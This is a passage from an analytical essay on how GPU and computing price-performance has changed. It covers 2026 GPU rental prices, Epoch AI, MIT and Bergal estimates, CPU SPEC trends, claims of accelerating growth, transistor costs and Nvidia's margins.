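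Rents rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* records that typical H100 contract prices fell to between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour in October 2025, then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. Yet the firm's composite index, which gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, hardly changed, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March.

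Such disagreements are common because the trackers measure different things. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. A price series that switched from one tracker to the other could therefore show a false rise of 29% or a false fall of 22%.

The trackers support the claim that rents for newer GPUs rose during 2026, but one of the most striking figures is misleading. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised rent for the most recently released chips rose 157%, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group consists of four models, and three of them (Nvidia's B200, B300 and RTX 5090) were probably not yet for rent at the earlier date. If so, the $2.12 was the price of the fourth, AMD's MI300X, which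 rose only 38%, to $2.92, by November 2026.

Prices for a single model avoid this problem. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news report of 4 December 2026, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data. The price of renting a B200 without a long contract rose 28% between May and November. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease. Rental prices rose clearly more for the B200 than for the older H100 and A100.

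At least one new chip was getting cheaper to rent at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85, with the B200's price rising over one week and the B300's falling. Sarı's index does not yet cover Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that followed them.

### Why rents can rise while chips improve

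Unlike a buyer, a renter pays for time on a chip, and the price of that time depends on how many chips are free. A better new chip normally lowers the rent on old ones. According to Cheah, the H100 was about three times as fast as the A100 for twice the price. If it also rented for twice as much, A100 owners would have to cut their rents by a third to match its speed per dollar. But when the new chip is sold out, renters can't switch to it, so they bid for whatever is left, and the rents of both chips can rise.

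Conditions in 2026 fit this explanation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in July that it could not meet demand. Google charged 40% more to guarantee one type of eight-GPU machine on chosen dates ($90.22 an hour) than to provide it to customers willing to wait in a queue ($64.44), although the machine was no faster. Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, but many of the others did not give their stock status.

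New chips were arriving quickly at the same time. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin hardware in its first quarter. The largest cloud companies put it into use in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (Eastmoney, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said on the same call that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Nvidia has an interest in showing that its old chips keep their value, and "up to" describes only the largest increase.

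The same report notes that the price users pay for each use of an AI model was still falling, which is compatible with rising rents. If better software lets a chip serve three times as many requests an hour, its owner can charge twice the rent while the chip cost of each request falls by a third.

Renters don't always get more speed per dollar from a new chip. Google describes Ironwood as four times as fast per chip as its previous TPU, Trillium, but charges 4.4 times as much for it, $12.00 an hour compared with $2.70. At those list prices, a given peak speed costs about 11% more on Ironwood. At the median rents in Sarı's index, $7.99 for a B200 and $3.92 for an H100, the B200 is better value only for work it does more than twice as fast.

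The gap between renting and buying has therefore varied a great deal. Cheah estimated that installing one H100 in a datacenter cost about $50,000, not counting electricity and cooling. Three years' rent came to the following multiples of that sum:

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Three years' rent / $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 peak | $8.00 | 4.2 |
| Early 2024 | $2.85 | 1.5 |
| August 2024, short rentals | $2.00 | 1.1 |
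| November 2026, median advertised price | $3.92 | 2.1 |

These swings are large compared with the progress the GPU studies were meant to detect. If the price of a given speed falls tenfold every 12 years, a fourfold drop in rent, like the one from $8 to $2, looks like seven years of progress. The B200's 28% rise in six months would cancel about 15 months of progress.

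## Larger GPU datasets from 2018 to 2026

Rents fluctuate too much to reveal a slow trend in hardware. Several later studies used a single purchase price for each chip, and most found faster progress than AI Impacts had. By their estimates, price-performance grows tenfold in roughly 5 to 10 years, compared with Bergal's 17 years for single precision.

### The Median Group's estimate and an objection to GPU trends

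In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and computing, the Median Group estimated that single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew tenfold every 5 years. That is close to the old norm of tenfold growth every four years, and two to three times as fast as AI Impacts had estimated a year earlier.

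Epoch AI found errors in the Median Group's work, which the group then corrected, and it is unclear whether the 5-year figure dates from before or after the correction. The analysts' method was also unusual. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the data but weighted each point by the square root of its value because the points did not lie on a straight line. With this weighting, AMD's RX 580 of 2017, at 29.1 GFLOPS per dollar, would count 3.5 times as much as the HD 3850 of 2007, at 2.4. Some readers thought an unweighted line fitted better. One suggested a curve that allowed for a slowdown, or two exponentials joined at some date.

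Another reader objected that a slow GPU trend has little bearing on AI, because AI researchers keep moving to new kinds of chip. The reader credited the move from CPUs to GPUs around 2012 with an immediate 50-fold gain. The next move was to chips specialised for neural networks. Google's first TPU, from 2016, performed 575 to 2,300 billion operations per second for each watt, compared with 30 billion for Nvidia's K80 of 2014.

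The objection is a good reason not to treat single-precision GPU prices as the price of AI computing, but it doesn't establish a faster long-run rate. Such jumps would matter a great deal if they kept happening. If GPUs improved tenfold every 12 years and researchers gained another factor of ten each decade by switching chips, the hardware they use would improve tenfold every 5.5 years. But the gain from leaving CPUs was available only once. The TPU comparison is per watt, not per dollar, and the first TPU could only run trained networks, not train them. In early 2018, Google's rented TPUs cost more for a given peak speed than Amazon's rented V100s.

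The same reader argued that hardware was a minor cost next to electricity, datacenters and salaries. A research team that costs $5 million a year costs about $14,000 each day it waits for results, so a faster machine may be worth a higher price. These costs affect which hardware a laboratory should buy, but not how quickly hardware improves.

### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data with prices and speeds for 413 GPUs from Sun and colleagues' dataset. After removing duplicates and near-identical versions of the same product, they had 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. They published their code but could not publish the data, which makes the result harder to check.

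They left out GPUs from before 2006. Of these 15 entries, 14 had no published peak speed, and the chips were built for graphics rather than general calculation. They also discarded the half-precision speeds of 20 GPUs as probable errors, because these were about 60 times lower than the chips' single-precision speeds. Some may have been real, since Nvidia designed several 2016 gaming cards to run half precision at 1/64 of their single-precision speed. Removing them probably did little harm, because the owner of such a card would use single precision instead.

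The main estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance:

log₁₀(peak single-precision speed per dollar) = a + b × release date

The slope b was 0.122 orders of magnitude per year, and 1/0.122 gives a tenfold time of about 8.2 years. Each model counts once, however many units it sold. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then repeated the fit for three subsets:

| GPUs in the fit | Number of GPUs | Tenfold time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
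| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, single precision | 470 | 8.17 | 7.45–9.04 |
| Used in machine learning, single precision | 26 | 6.86 | 5.12–10.39 |
| Best value in each month, single precision | 57 | 9.81 | 8.45–11.71 |
| All with half-precision data | 91 | 7.64 | 5.60–12.03 |

For the machine-learning subset, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu searched 75 papers on milestone AI models and found 42 kinds of GPU, of which 26 were in their data. The faster trend in this subset may reflect which GPUs laboratories chose rather than faster progress in hardware. The older GPUs were of middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suggested that laboratories had begun spending more on top chips. With only 26 GPUs, the difference from the full sample was also not statistically significant.

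The best-value subset is closest to what AI Impacts measured, and it improved more slowly than the full sample. Over 15 years, the difference in slopes amounts to a factor of two, so the average new card must have been catching up with the best one. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu describe this difference as statistically significant, although the two intervals overlap. If the slopes are independent, the difference is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance.

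The half-precision result depends heavily on which cards were in the sample. For these 91 GPUs, speed grew tenfold in 9.68 years, more slowly than speed per dollar. Their prices must therefore have fallen by about 6% a year, while prices in the full sample rose by about 2% a year. This may be because the earliest cards with half-precision figures were expensive models.

As a check, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also fitted a trend to the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, including many without a known price, and found almost the same growth. This suggests that the 470 GPUs improved in speed at a typical rate, but it can't show whether the unpriced cards were better or worse value. The interval for the full sample is also too narrow, because cards from the same generation share a design and are not independent observations.

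Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible, which implies a tenfold gain every 6.6 to 10 years. For the average new GPU, this contradicts AI Impacts' claim that a tenfold gain takes a decade or more. The evidence for the best-value GPUs is less decisive, since the interval for a tenfold gain, 8.45 to 11.71 years, overlaps the lower end of AI Impacts' 2017 range.

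One of the study's authors later judged it accurate in a narrow sense but potentially misleading. In the author's view, single precision was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it left out Tensor Cores and smaller number formats. The author had come to think effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

### Why the estimates range from 8 to 17 years

Epoch AI's 8.2 years and Bergal's 17 years both describe growth in peak single-precision speed per dollar. Intermediate estimates from the two studies can divide the gap between these figures into steps. It is convenient to measure the steps in orders of magnitude per year because they then add up to the full gap.

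| Estimate | Tenfold time (years) | Orders of magnitude per year | Change from previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 0.122 | – |
| Epoch AI, best value each month, 2006–2021 | 9.8 | 0.102 | −0.020 |
| Bergal, best release prices, 2007–2020 | 12.5 | 0.080 | −0.022 |
| Bergal, best release prices from 2011 | 13.5 | 0.074 | −0.006 |
| Bergal, best active prices, 2011–2020 | 17 | 0.059 | −0.015 |

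About a third of the gap comes from tracking the best-value cards instead of the average card. Buyers who always choose the cheapest computing gain nothing when poor-value cards improve, so the slower rate is the one relevant to them.

Switching from release prices to active prices explains another quarter, because discounts on older cards shrank between 2011 and 2020. Epoch AI's data have one price per model, so they can't show this change.

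The remaining two steps, which make up over 40% of the gap, come from differences in the cards and years covered. Epoch AI's period includes 2006 and most of 2007, when GPUs were only beginning to do general calculations. It also continues to 2021, while Bergal's data end in January 2020, in the middle of a pause that began in 2017. The difference in years probably explains part of the two steps, but separating its effect from that of the choice of cards would require both datasets.

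AI Impacts converted its prices to 2019 dollars, whereas Epoch AI does not mention any adjustment for inflation. If Epoch AI's prices are nominal, adjusting them for inflation of 2% a year would widen the gap by shortening the time for a tenfold improvement in price-performance from 8.2 to 7.6 years for all GPUs, and from 9.8 to about 9.0 years for the best-value GPUs.

The two figures are therefore compatible. The average new GPU's speed per dollar rose tenfold about every eight years, while that of the cheapest computing in American online shops grew half as fast. But the choice between release and active prices can't fully explain the difference, because Bergal's estimates show slower growth than Epoch AI's even when they use release prices.

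### The 14.7 years attributed to Bergal

When Epoch AI compared its results with earlier work, it listed Bergal's single-precision tenfold time as 14.7 years. It did not explain how it got this number, which probably comes from confusing a fall in price with a rise in speed per dollar.

Bergal reported that the best release price for a given speed fell by 17% a year in single precision, 26% in half precision and 46% for half-precision fused multiply-adds. Treating those percentages as growth in speed per dollar gives:

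ln 10 / ln 1.17 = 14.7 years

ln 10 / ln 1.26 = 10.0 years

ln 10 / ln 1.46 = 6.1 years

These are exactly the three figures in Epoch AI's table. For a price that falls 17% a year, the correct calculation is ln 10 / −ln 0.83, or 12.4 years. The other two figures become 7.6 and 3.7 years. All three match Bergal's rounded release-price estimates of 12.5, 8 and 4 years.

The 10.0 years happens to equal Bergal's headline estimate for half precision, which came from active prices, so the table looks more accurate than it is. Epoch AI's data are closer to release prices than to active prices, so comparing its own 8.2 years with 12.4 years is fairer. For fused multiply-adds, the error makes the disagreement between the studies look smaller than it is. Epoch AI compared its half-precision doubling time of 2.3 years with the 1.8 years it attributed to Bergal, but the correct figure from release prices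 is 1.1 years.

### Datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from gaming cards, but large AI developers mostly buy datacenter chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a January 2026 paper from MIT, covers 102 datacenter chips released from 2007 to 2025. The researchers found launch prices for 68 of them, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000, and fitted exponential trends to peak speed per dollar.

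At the resulting rates, price-performance grows tenfold in 8.5 years at single precision and 6.7 years at half precision (doubling times of 2.5 and 2.0 years). These rates are based on nominal prices. Adjusting for 2% annual inflation would shorten the tenfold times to about 7.9 and 6.4 years.

The researchers also separately estimated trends for the fastest chip of each year. Those 18 chips gained speed more quickly than the whole range, but their prices rose 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for the whole range. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price shows that their performance per dollar would take about 9.2 years to grow tenfold at single precision and 7.2 years at half precision, slightly slower than for the whole range.

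Both versions seem to contradict the claim that a tenfold gain takes more than a decade, but much of the half-precision gain came from specialised circuits. Before 2016, Nvidia's chips had no hardware for half precision, so the researchers used the chips' single-precision speeds. They estimate that adding half-precision hardware and then Tensor Cores raised speed roughly tenfold.

At the fitted rate, half-precision speed per dollar rose by about 2.7 orders of magnitude over the 18 years. Without the order of magnitude from those two changes, it would have risen by 1.7 orders, or tenfold every 11 years, nearly. The single-precision trend also includes a boost from the 32-bit Tensor Cores introduced in 2020.

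Since 2020, Tensor Cores have been able to double their peak speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Including this feature shortens the time for a tenfold improvement to 6.9 years at single precision and 5.7 years at half precision. Many programs do not meet the condition, so the figures without it are the better general guide.

### Epoch AI's later hardware data and Our World in Data's chart

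Epoch AI has since built a larger database of machine-learning hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* compares its results with rates from Epoch AI's later work, which covered about 170 devices. In that work, speed per dollar grew 30% a year at both single and half precision, or tenfold every 8.8 years, which is close to Epoch AI's original estimate of 8.2 years.

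At single precision, Epoch AI's 30% is also very close to the MIT researchers' 31%. However, speed grew 28% a year in Epoch AI's broader sample and 51% a year among the Nvidia datacenter chips in the MIT study. Higher prices for the Nvidia chips offset most of that difference. Epoch AI also analysed Tensor Cores separately, while the MIT researchers switched to Tensor Core speeds as soon as they were available.

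The MIT paper also discusses an estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who used TechPowerUp's broad list of Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They reported that the price of a given single-precision speed fell about 24% a year, which would mean a tenfold fall in 8.4 years. They also reported that speed grew 23% a year and prices fell 1% a year. As ordinary percentages, those two rates imply a fall of only 19.5% a year, or tenfold in 10.6 years. If all three are natural-log rates, they are consistent and the tenfold time is 9.6 years. The estimate therefore doesn't establish whether a tenfold fall takes more or less than ten years.

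Our World in Data's chart of GPU performance per dollar uses Epoch AI's database, so it is not a further independent test. By March 2026, Our World in Data included only GPUs that were used to train AI models with over a billion parameters or were designed specifically for machine learning. It gives no growth rate.

Our World in Data has changed its description of the chart, although the source is the same. In October 2025, it described the speeds as results from AI benchmarks, but in the March 2026 version it describes them as theoretical peaks. Epoch AI's database consists largely of technical specifications, so the newer description is more likely to be right. Readers who relied on the older one would think the chart showed performance on real tasks.

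Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), an article on the growth of AI systems, reports that GPU speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, citing Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's study. That trend covers 2006 to 2021, but the article still gave the figure in November 2026, so a reader could easily mistake it for a current measurement.

All these series use the price of the chip or card alone. For leading datacenter GPUs, Epoch AI also divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the rest of the server and the connections between its chips. It then adjusts for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry. If the cost of the rest of the server rises faster than the cost of the chips, this method will show slower progress than card prices do.

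### Spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's newest estimate of price-performance growth is its highest. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them. The calculation covered 24 chips and gave the best-selling ones the most weight. After adjustment for inflation, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it grows tenfold every 5.8 years, with a 90% interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

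Epoch AI compared chips that use different number formats by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the size of its numbers therefore scores the same, which avoids the main fault of Huang's law.

The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, slow enough that a tenfold gain would take about 40 years. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The three years contain only one such transition, so the average depends heavily on where the period begins and ends. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

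Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap in these data because Epoch AI priced them at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e appeared to offer 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. But these chips did not cause the overall growth, because performance per dollar for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips.

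The number format matters more. More than half of the spending in the last quarter went to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. The MIT paper lists a peak of 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits for the closely related B300. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000 trillion, so the chip scores 56% higher at 4 bits.

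Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed. It says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016. Nvidia rated the P100 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 304 trillion when multiplied by the number of bits. On this measure, the B300's performance is 184 times the P100's at 4 bits and 118 times at 8 bits.

Many AI programs can't use 4-bit numbers throughout. If the GB300 is counted at 8 bits, growth between the first and last quarters is about 30% a year instead of about 40%, which is close to the rate in Epoch AI's earlier data. A tenfold improvement then takes about 9 years instead of about 7. The newest figures are therefore evidence against a tenfold time of 17 years for AI chips, but buyers who can't use the smallest number formats have seen much less of the recent acceleration.

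## Whether the rate of improvement changed

A fair test for a slowdown uses the same measure of speed, kind of price and class of machine before and after the supposed change. AI Impacts changed all three when it compared graphics cards with a norm based mostly on whole computers.

Without a matching baseline, the estimated size of the slowdown depends on which older series is used for comparison. The PassMark trend of 12 years is three times as long as the four-year norm, but only about 1.6 times as long as the 7.7 years that AI Impacts gives for FLOPS since the 1940s.

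The choice of baseline also determines whether six years of data could reveal a slowdown. If price-performance grew tenfold every 12 years, after six years it would be ten times lower than at the four-year rate, an obvious gap. It would be less than two times lower than at the 7.7-year rate, a difference within the error of AI Impacts' data.

### CPUs from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton came closer to a fair test by following only CPUs on one family of benchmarks, the SPEC tests, which Nordhaus had also used. Some SPEC tests use integers and others use floating-point numbers. For each kind, SPEC gives a "speed" score for how quickly a machine finishes one task and a "rate" score for how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Chips with many cores do much better on rate than on speed.

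SPEC replaced its programs in 2006 and 2017, so Coyle and Hampton linked scores from different versions using machines tested on both. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 one, so they multiplied every 2017 score by 8.4. This assumes the ratio is the same for every machine. They then matched the scores to CPU prices from PassMark's archived lists and two hardware databases, and converted the prices to 2021 dollars. Of the roughly 5,000 to 8,000 observations per test, only 204 to 299 had a price.

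To find out whether the trend had changed, they fitted a line that could bend in 2005 and 2015:

log₁₀(cost of computing) = b₀ + b₁ × year + b₂ × (years since 2005) + b₃ × (years since 2015)

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates. The slope is therefore b₁ until 2005, b₁ + b₂ for the next decade and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ after 2015. For integer rate, the three coefficients are −0.254, 0.145 and 0.058, which gives slopes of −0.254, −0.109 and −0.051. The tenfold times in years are:

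| SPEC test | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer, rate | 3.9 | 9.1 | 20 |
| Integer, speed | 9.1 | 16 | 42 |
| Floating point, rate | 3.8 | 9.6 | 24 |
| Floating point, speed | 6.5 | 12 | Cost rose |
| Average of the four slopes | 5.1 | 11 | 71 |

The averages suggest that the rate of progress in CPUs halved after 2005 and that progress almost stopped after 2015, when a tenfold fall in the cost of computing would take 70 years. But the 70-year figure depends heavily on the test of floating-point speed, on which the cost rose after 2015 at a pace that would make it ten times higher in about 16 years. The average of the other three slopes gives a tenfold fall in 26 years. Even with all four tests, the 95% interval runs from 40 to about 310 years, so the estimate shows little more than that progress was very slow.

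Results also vary widely between tests in the earlier periods. At the rates seen from 2000 to 2005, a tenfold gain took under four years for many independent tasks, but would have taken nine years for a single integer task that had to finish quickly. The four-year norm never held for every kind of CPU work, even at the end of the fast period.

SPEC's users mostly test high-end servers, for industries such as finance and telecommunications, so the results are weaker evidence about personal computers and phones. Pandemic shortages may have raised prices from 2020, although the slowdown had begun before then. For machines with several chips, Coyle and Hampton multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which probably overstates what buyers paid.

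### Moving the break dates

Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, and 2015 to space the breaks about evenly. A line with fixed breaks can only bend where the researcher lets it, so they also tried breaks at the start of 2006, 2013 and 2017, based on how the CPU data were spread over time. They did the same for Epoch AI's 470 GPUs. The tenfold times in years become:

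| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | GPUs, single precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–06 | 6.7 | No data |
| 2006–13 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2013–17 | No improvement | 8.2 |
| 2017–22 | 16 | 16 |

The CPU slowdown of the mid-2000s nearly disappears. The time for a tenfold improvement lengthens from 6.7 to 8.0 years, instead of from 5 to 11. CPU progress then stops for about four years and partly recovers. According to the paper's abstract, the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s but not earlier, which fits this pattern better than it fits the paper's main results. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) describes a slight slowdown around 2010. The CPU data show a slowdown by the mid-2010s under either set of breaks, but they are too sparse to date it precisely.

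The GPU result is the closest to a fair test of AI Impacts' claim because it uses the same measure, kind of price and class of machine throughout. With a single break in the trend in 2015, the time needed for a tenfold improvement rises from 7.0 to 12.3 years (95% interval 8.8 to 20), a statistically significant change. The slowdown is real but modest, a factor of 1.75 rather than the threefold drop that the four-year norm implies.

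With the alternative breaks, GPUs improved almost as fast from 2013 to 2017 as they had since 2006, and improvement slowed markedly only afterwards. Improvement in the average new GPU had therefore hardly slowed when AI Impacts published its estimate in November 2017. AI Impacts' rate could still be correct, because it tracked the best-value cards, which improved more slowly than the average card.

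### Mixed indexes and cloud prices

A buyer who moves from CPUs to GPUs can get more computing for the same money even if both are improving slowly. To allow for this, Coyle and Hampton combined the two cost series. They had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs, so they tried three assumptions. In the first, GPUs' share starts at 1% in 2006 and grows 10% a year, reaching 5% by the end of the data. In the second, it grows 30% a year and reaches 50%. The third uses the share of GPUs in the Top500 list of supercomputers, which reaches 45%.

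From 2005 to 2015, the combined tenfold time is 10 to 11 years under every assumption about GPU adoption. After 2015, it is 54 years with few GPUs, 17 years with the Top500 shares and 12 years with many GPUs. The 12-year rate is slightly faster than the rate for GPUs alone, which is possible because the average cost also falls when users switch to cheaper hardware. Whether improvement in computing in general slowed after 2015 therefore depends mostly on the assumed level of GPU adoption, which nobody had the data to check.

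Coyle and Hampton also tracked what Amazon charged UK customers for two popular classes of cloud server from 2010 to 2022, adjusting for inflation and for faster hardware. According to Hampton, the adjusted prices fell to less than a tenth of their level a decade earlier. They fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the UK market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. This slowdown came at about the same time as the one in the chip data, but part of the earlier fall was a response to competition, so the slowdown may not have been caused by hardware.

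### The case for accelerating growth

Some researchers have argued that growth in computing per dollar is speeding up over the long run, which would make a slow decade a pause. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) described a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980 and a faster pace since then. At these rates, a tenfold gain took about 13 years in the first period, 7 in the second and just over 3 after 1980.

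Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant growth rate by fitting Koh and Magee's series with a curve whose shape depends on a parameter, λ. When λ is zero, the curve is an exponential with a fixed doubling time. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years each year until it reaches zero and the curve goes to infinity. The best-fitting λ was negative in every series.

Nagy and colleagues pointed out that a curve of this kind must eventually fail, because infinite performance is impossible. They could not say when, because the margins of error were too large. Two ordinary exponentials joined at a break fit the data on calculations per dollar slightly better than the curve did, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. That model resembles the single wartime break that Nordhaus found, and it predicts no further acceleration. His figures by decade also fit poorly with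 smooth acceleration, since growth slowed in each decade from 1945 to 1985.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), applied the argument to recent estimates. Its author added a 2023 graphics card (AMD's RX 7600) to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900 and found it close to the old curve. In the author's fit, the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking. The author argued that studies finding doubling times of two or three years cover only the GPU era, and that every type of hardware improves slowly at first, accelerates and then levels off before another replaces it. Extending the old curve gave roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold from extending the recent trend.

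The essay's strongest point is that the leading type of hardware changes, as a reader of the Median Group's work had also noted. In an investor's 2023 update of the same chart on steve.blog, the lead passes from CPUs to GPUs and then to chips specialised for neural networks.

But the essay's card, the RX 7600, doesn't show accelerating progress. At $270 for 21.4 trillion FLOPS, it gives about 79 GFLOPS per dollar. That is a rate of tenfold growth in price-performance about every 14 or 15 years, whether measured from AMD's HD 4770 of 2009 or its RX 580 of 2017. Even doubling every two years would have produced a 128-fold gain since 2009, but the actual gain was ninefold. The card can still lie near a century-long curve because the chart's logarithmic scale covers many orders of magnitude, and because graphics cards had already brought a large one-time gain over the CPUs before them.

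The essay's comparison of newer chips has a similar fault. It lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but a commenter pointed out that this was the card's speed for general arithmetic. On its Tensor Cores, counted the same way as the essay's figure for Nvidia's H100, the card reaches 1,321 trillion. Correcting this entry improves the card's price-performance 16-fold, equal to nearly four years of progress at the essay's rate.

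Exponential forecasts from 2006 would have been too high, although the author also claimed that such forecasts had always been too low over the past century. At the rate Nordhaus found for 1995–2006, computing per dollar would have risen about 16,000-fold between 2006 and 2022. By Coyle and Hampton's main estimates, it rose eightfold for CPUs and about 70-fold for GPUs.

The gap is much smaller after accounting for the switch from CPUs to GPUs. A buyer who used CPUs until 2012, gained 50-fold at once by switching to GPUs (the figure the Median Group's reader suggested) and then followed the GPU trend would have gained about 1,700-fold in total by 2022. That is tenfold every 4.9 years, almost exactly the long-run average for MIPS. Changes of hardware can therefore plausibly sustain the old exponential trend, but in this case they don't accelerate it.

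The data that Muehlhauser and Rieber added also showed ordinary exponential growth. As an example of a failed extrapolation, they cited a 2005 book in which Kurzweil used an industry roadmap to project processor clock speeds to 2016. Actual speeds fell far short of the projection.

Progress so far has fallen short of the forecast for 2030. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, performance per dollar would have risen almost eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. It rose 2.5-fold in Epoch AI's figures on chip spending, which include gains from new designs and low-precision number formats. A new kind of hardware could still bring the total gain to a thousandfold by 2030, but it would have to improve performance per dollar another 400-fold in about five years.

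### Power limits

The usual explanation for slower progress is the end of Dennard scaling. Clock speeds stalled, so a single task gained less from each new generation of processors. Coyle and Hampton's results show this effect in integer speed scores, which grew tenfold every 8 years before 2005, every 14 years over the next decade, and every 26 years after 2015.

Rate scores didn't slow at the same time, because makers used their extra transistors to add cores. Integer rate scores grew tenfold every 6.6 years from 2005 to 2015, compared with every 8.2 years before, and slowed only after 2015, to tenfold every 13 years. Power limits therefore explain the early slowdown in single tasks, but they don't by themselves explain a slowdown in parallel work ten years later. The timing fits somewhat better for GPUs, since the largest cards reached their practical power limit between 2010 and 2012.

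### The cost of transistors

If the cost per transistor stays the same, a chip with twice as many transistors costs twice as much to make. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Zvi Or-Bach, a chip executive, found in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. Or-Bach had an interest in this result because his company promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Milind Shah of Google later found the same. Shah's figures show that the cost of 100 million gates, the small circuits that make up a chip's logic, had risen slightly since the 28-nanometre generation entered mass production in 2012.

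The stall in transistor costs could account for the whole GPU slowdown. Before the stall, each generation cut the cost of a transistor to about 0.7 of its previous level. With a new generation every two years, that contributed 0.077 orders of magnitude a year to price-performance, more than the 0.061 orders of magnitude a year by which the GPU trend slowed after 2015. The stall also came at about the right time, and of the proposed causes, it fits the GPU data of the 2010s best.

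Reports conflict on how much prices will rise for the newest generation of chips. Design & Reuse, a chip-industry site, expected TSMC, which earns about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, to raise prices for its advanced processes by 5–10% in 2026, and by much more for 2-nanometre wafers. PhoneArena cites a Taiwanese report that those wafers would cost about $30,000, only 10–20% more than the previous generation rather than the 50% others had calculated. At that price, the cost per transistor would not rise.

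Weaker competition could also keep prices high. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers of leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026, and attributes the decline to the cost of equipment. The machines that print the finest circuits now start at about $220 million each, and the next generation costs around $380 million.

### Demand and profit margins

For the most expensive AI chips, the cost of transistors now has little direct effect on the price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a profit margin of about 80%, which implies a price of roughly $32,000. The part that does the calculating makes up less than 15% of the production cost, or about 3% of the price. Memory costs $2,900 and advanced packaging $1,100. Epoch AI based the estimate on public reports and analysts' figures because Nvidia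 does not publish most of these costs.

A high gross margin makes computing more expensive, but it slows the rate of improvement only while it is rising. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026, up from 72.5% a year earlier. Its revenue therefore rose from 3.6 to 4.0 times its production costs. If the mix of products stayed the same, that increase would have raised prices by 10%, enough to cancel about six months of progress if price-performance improves tenfold every 12 years.

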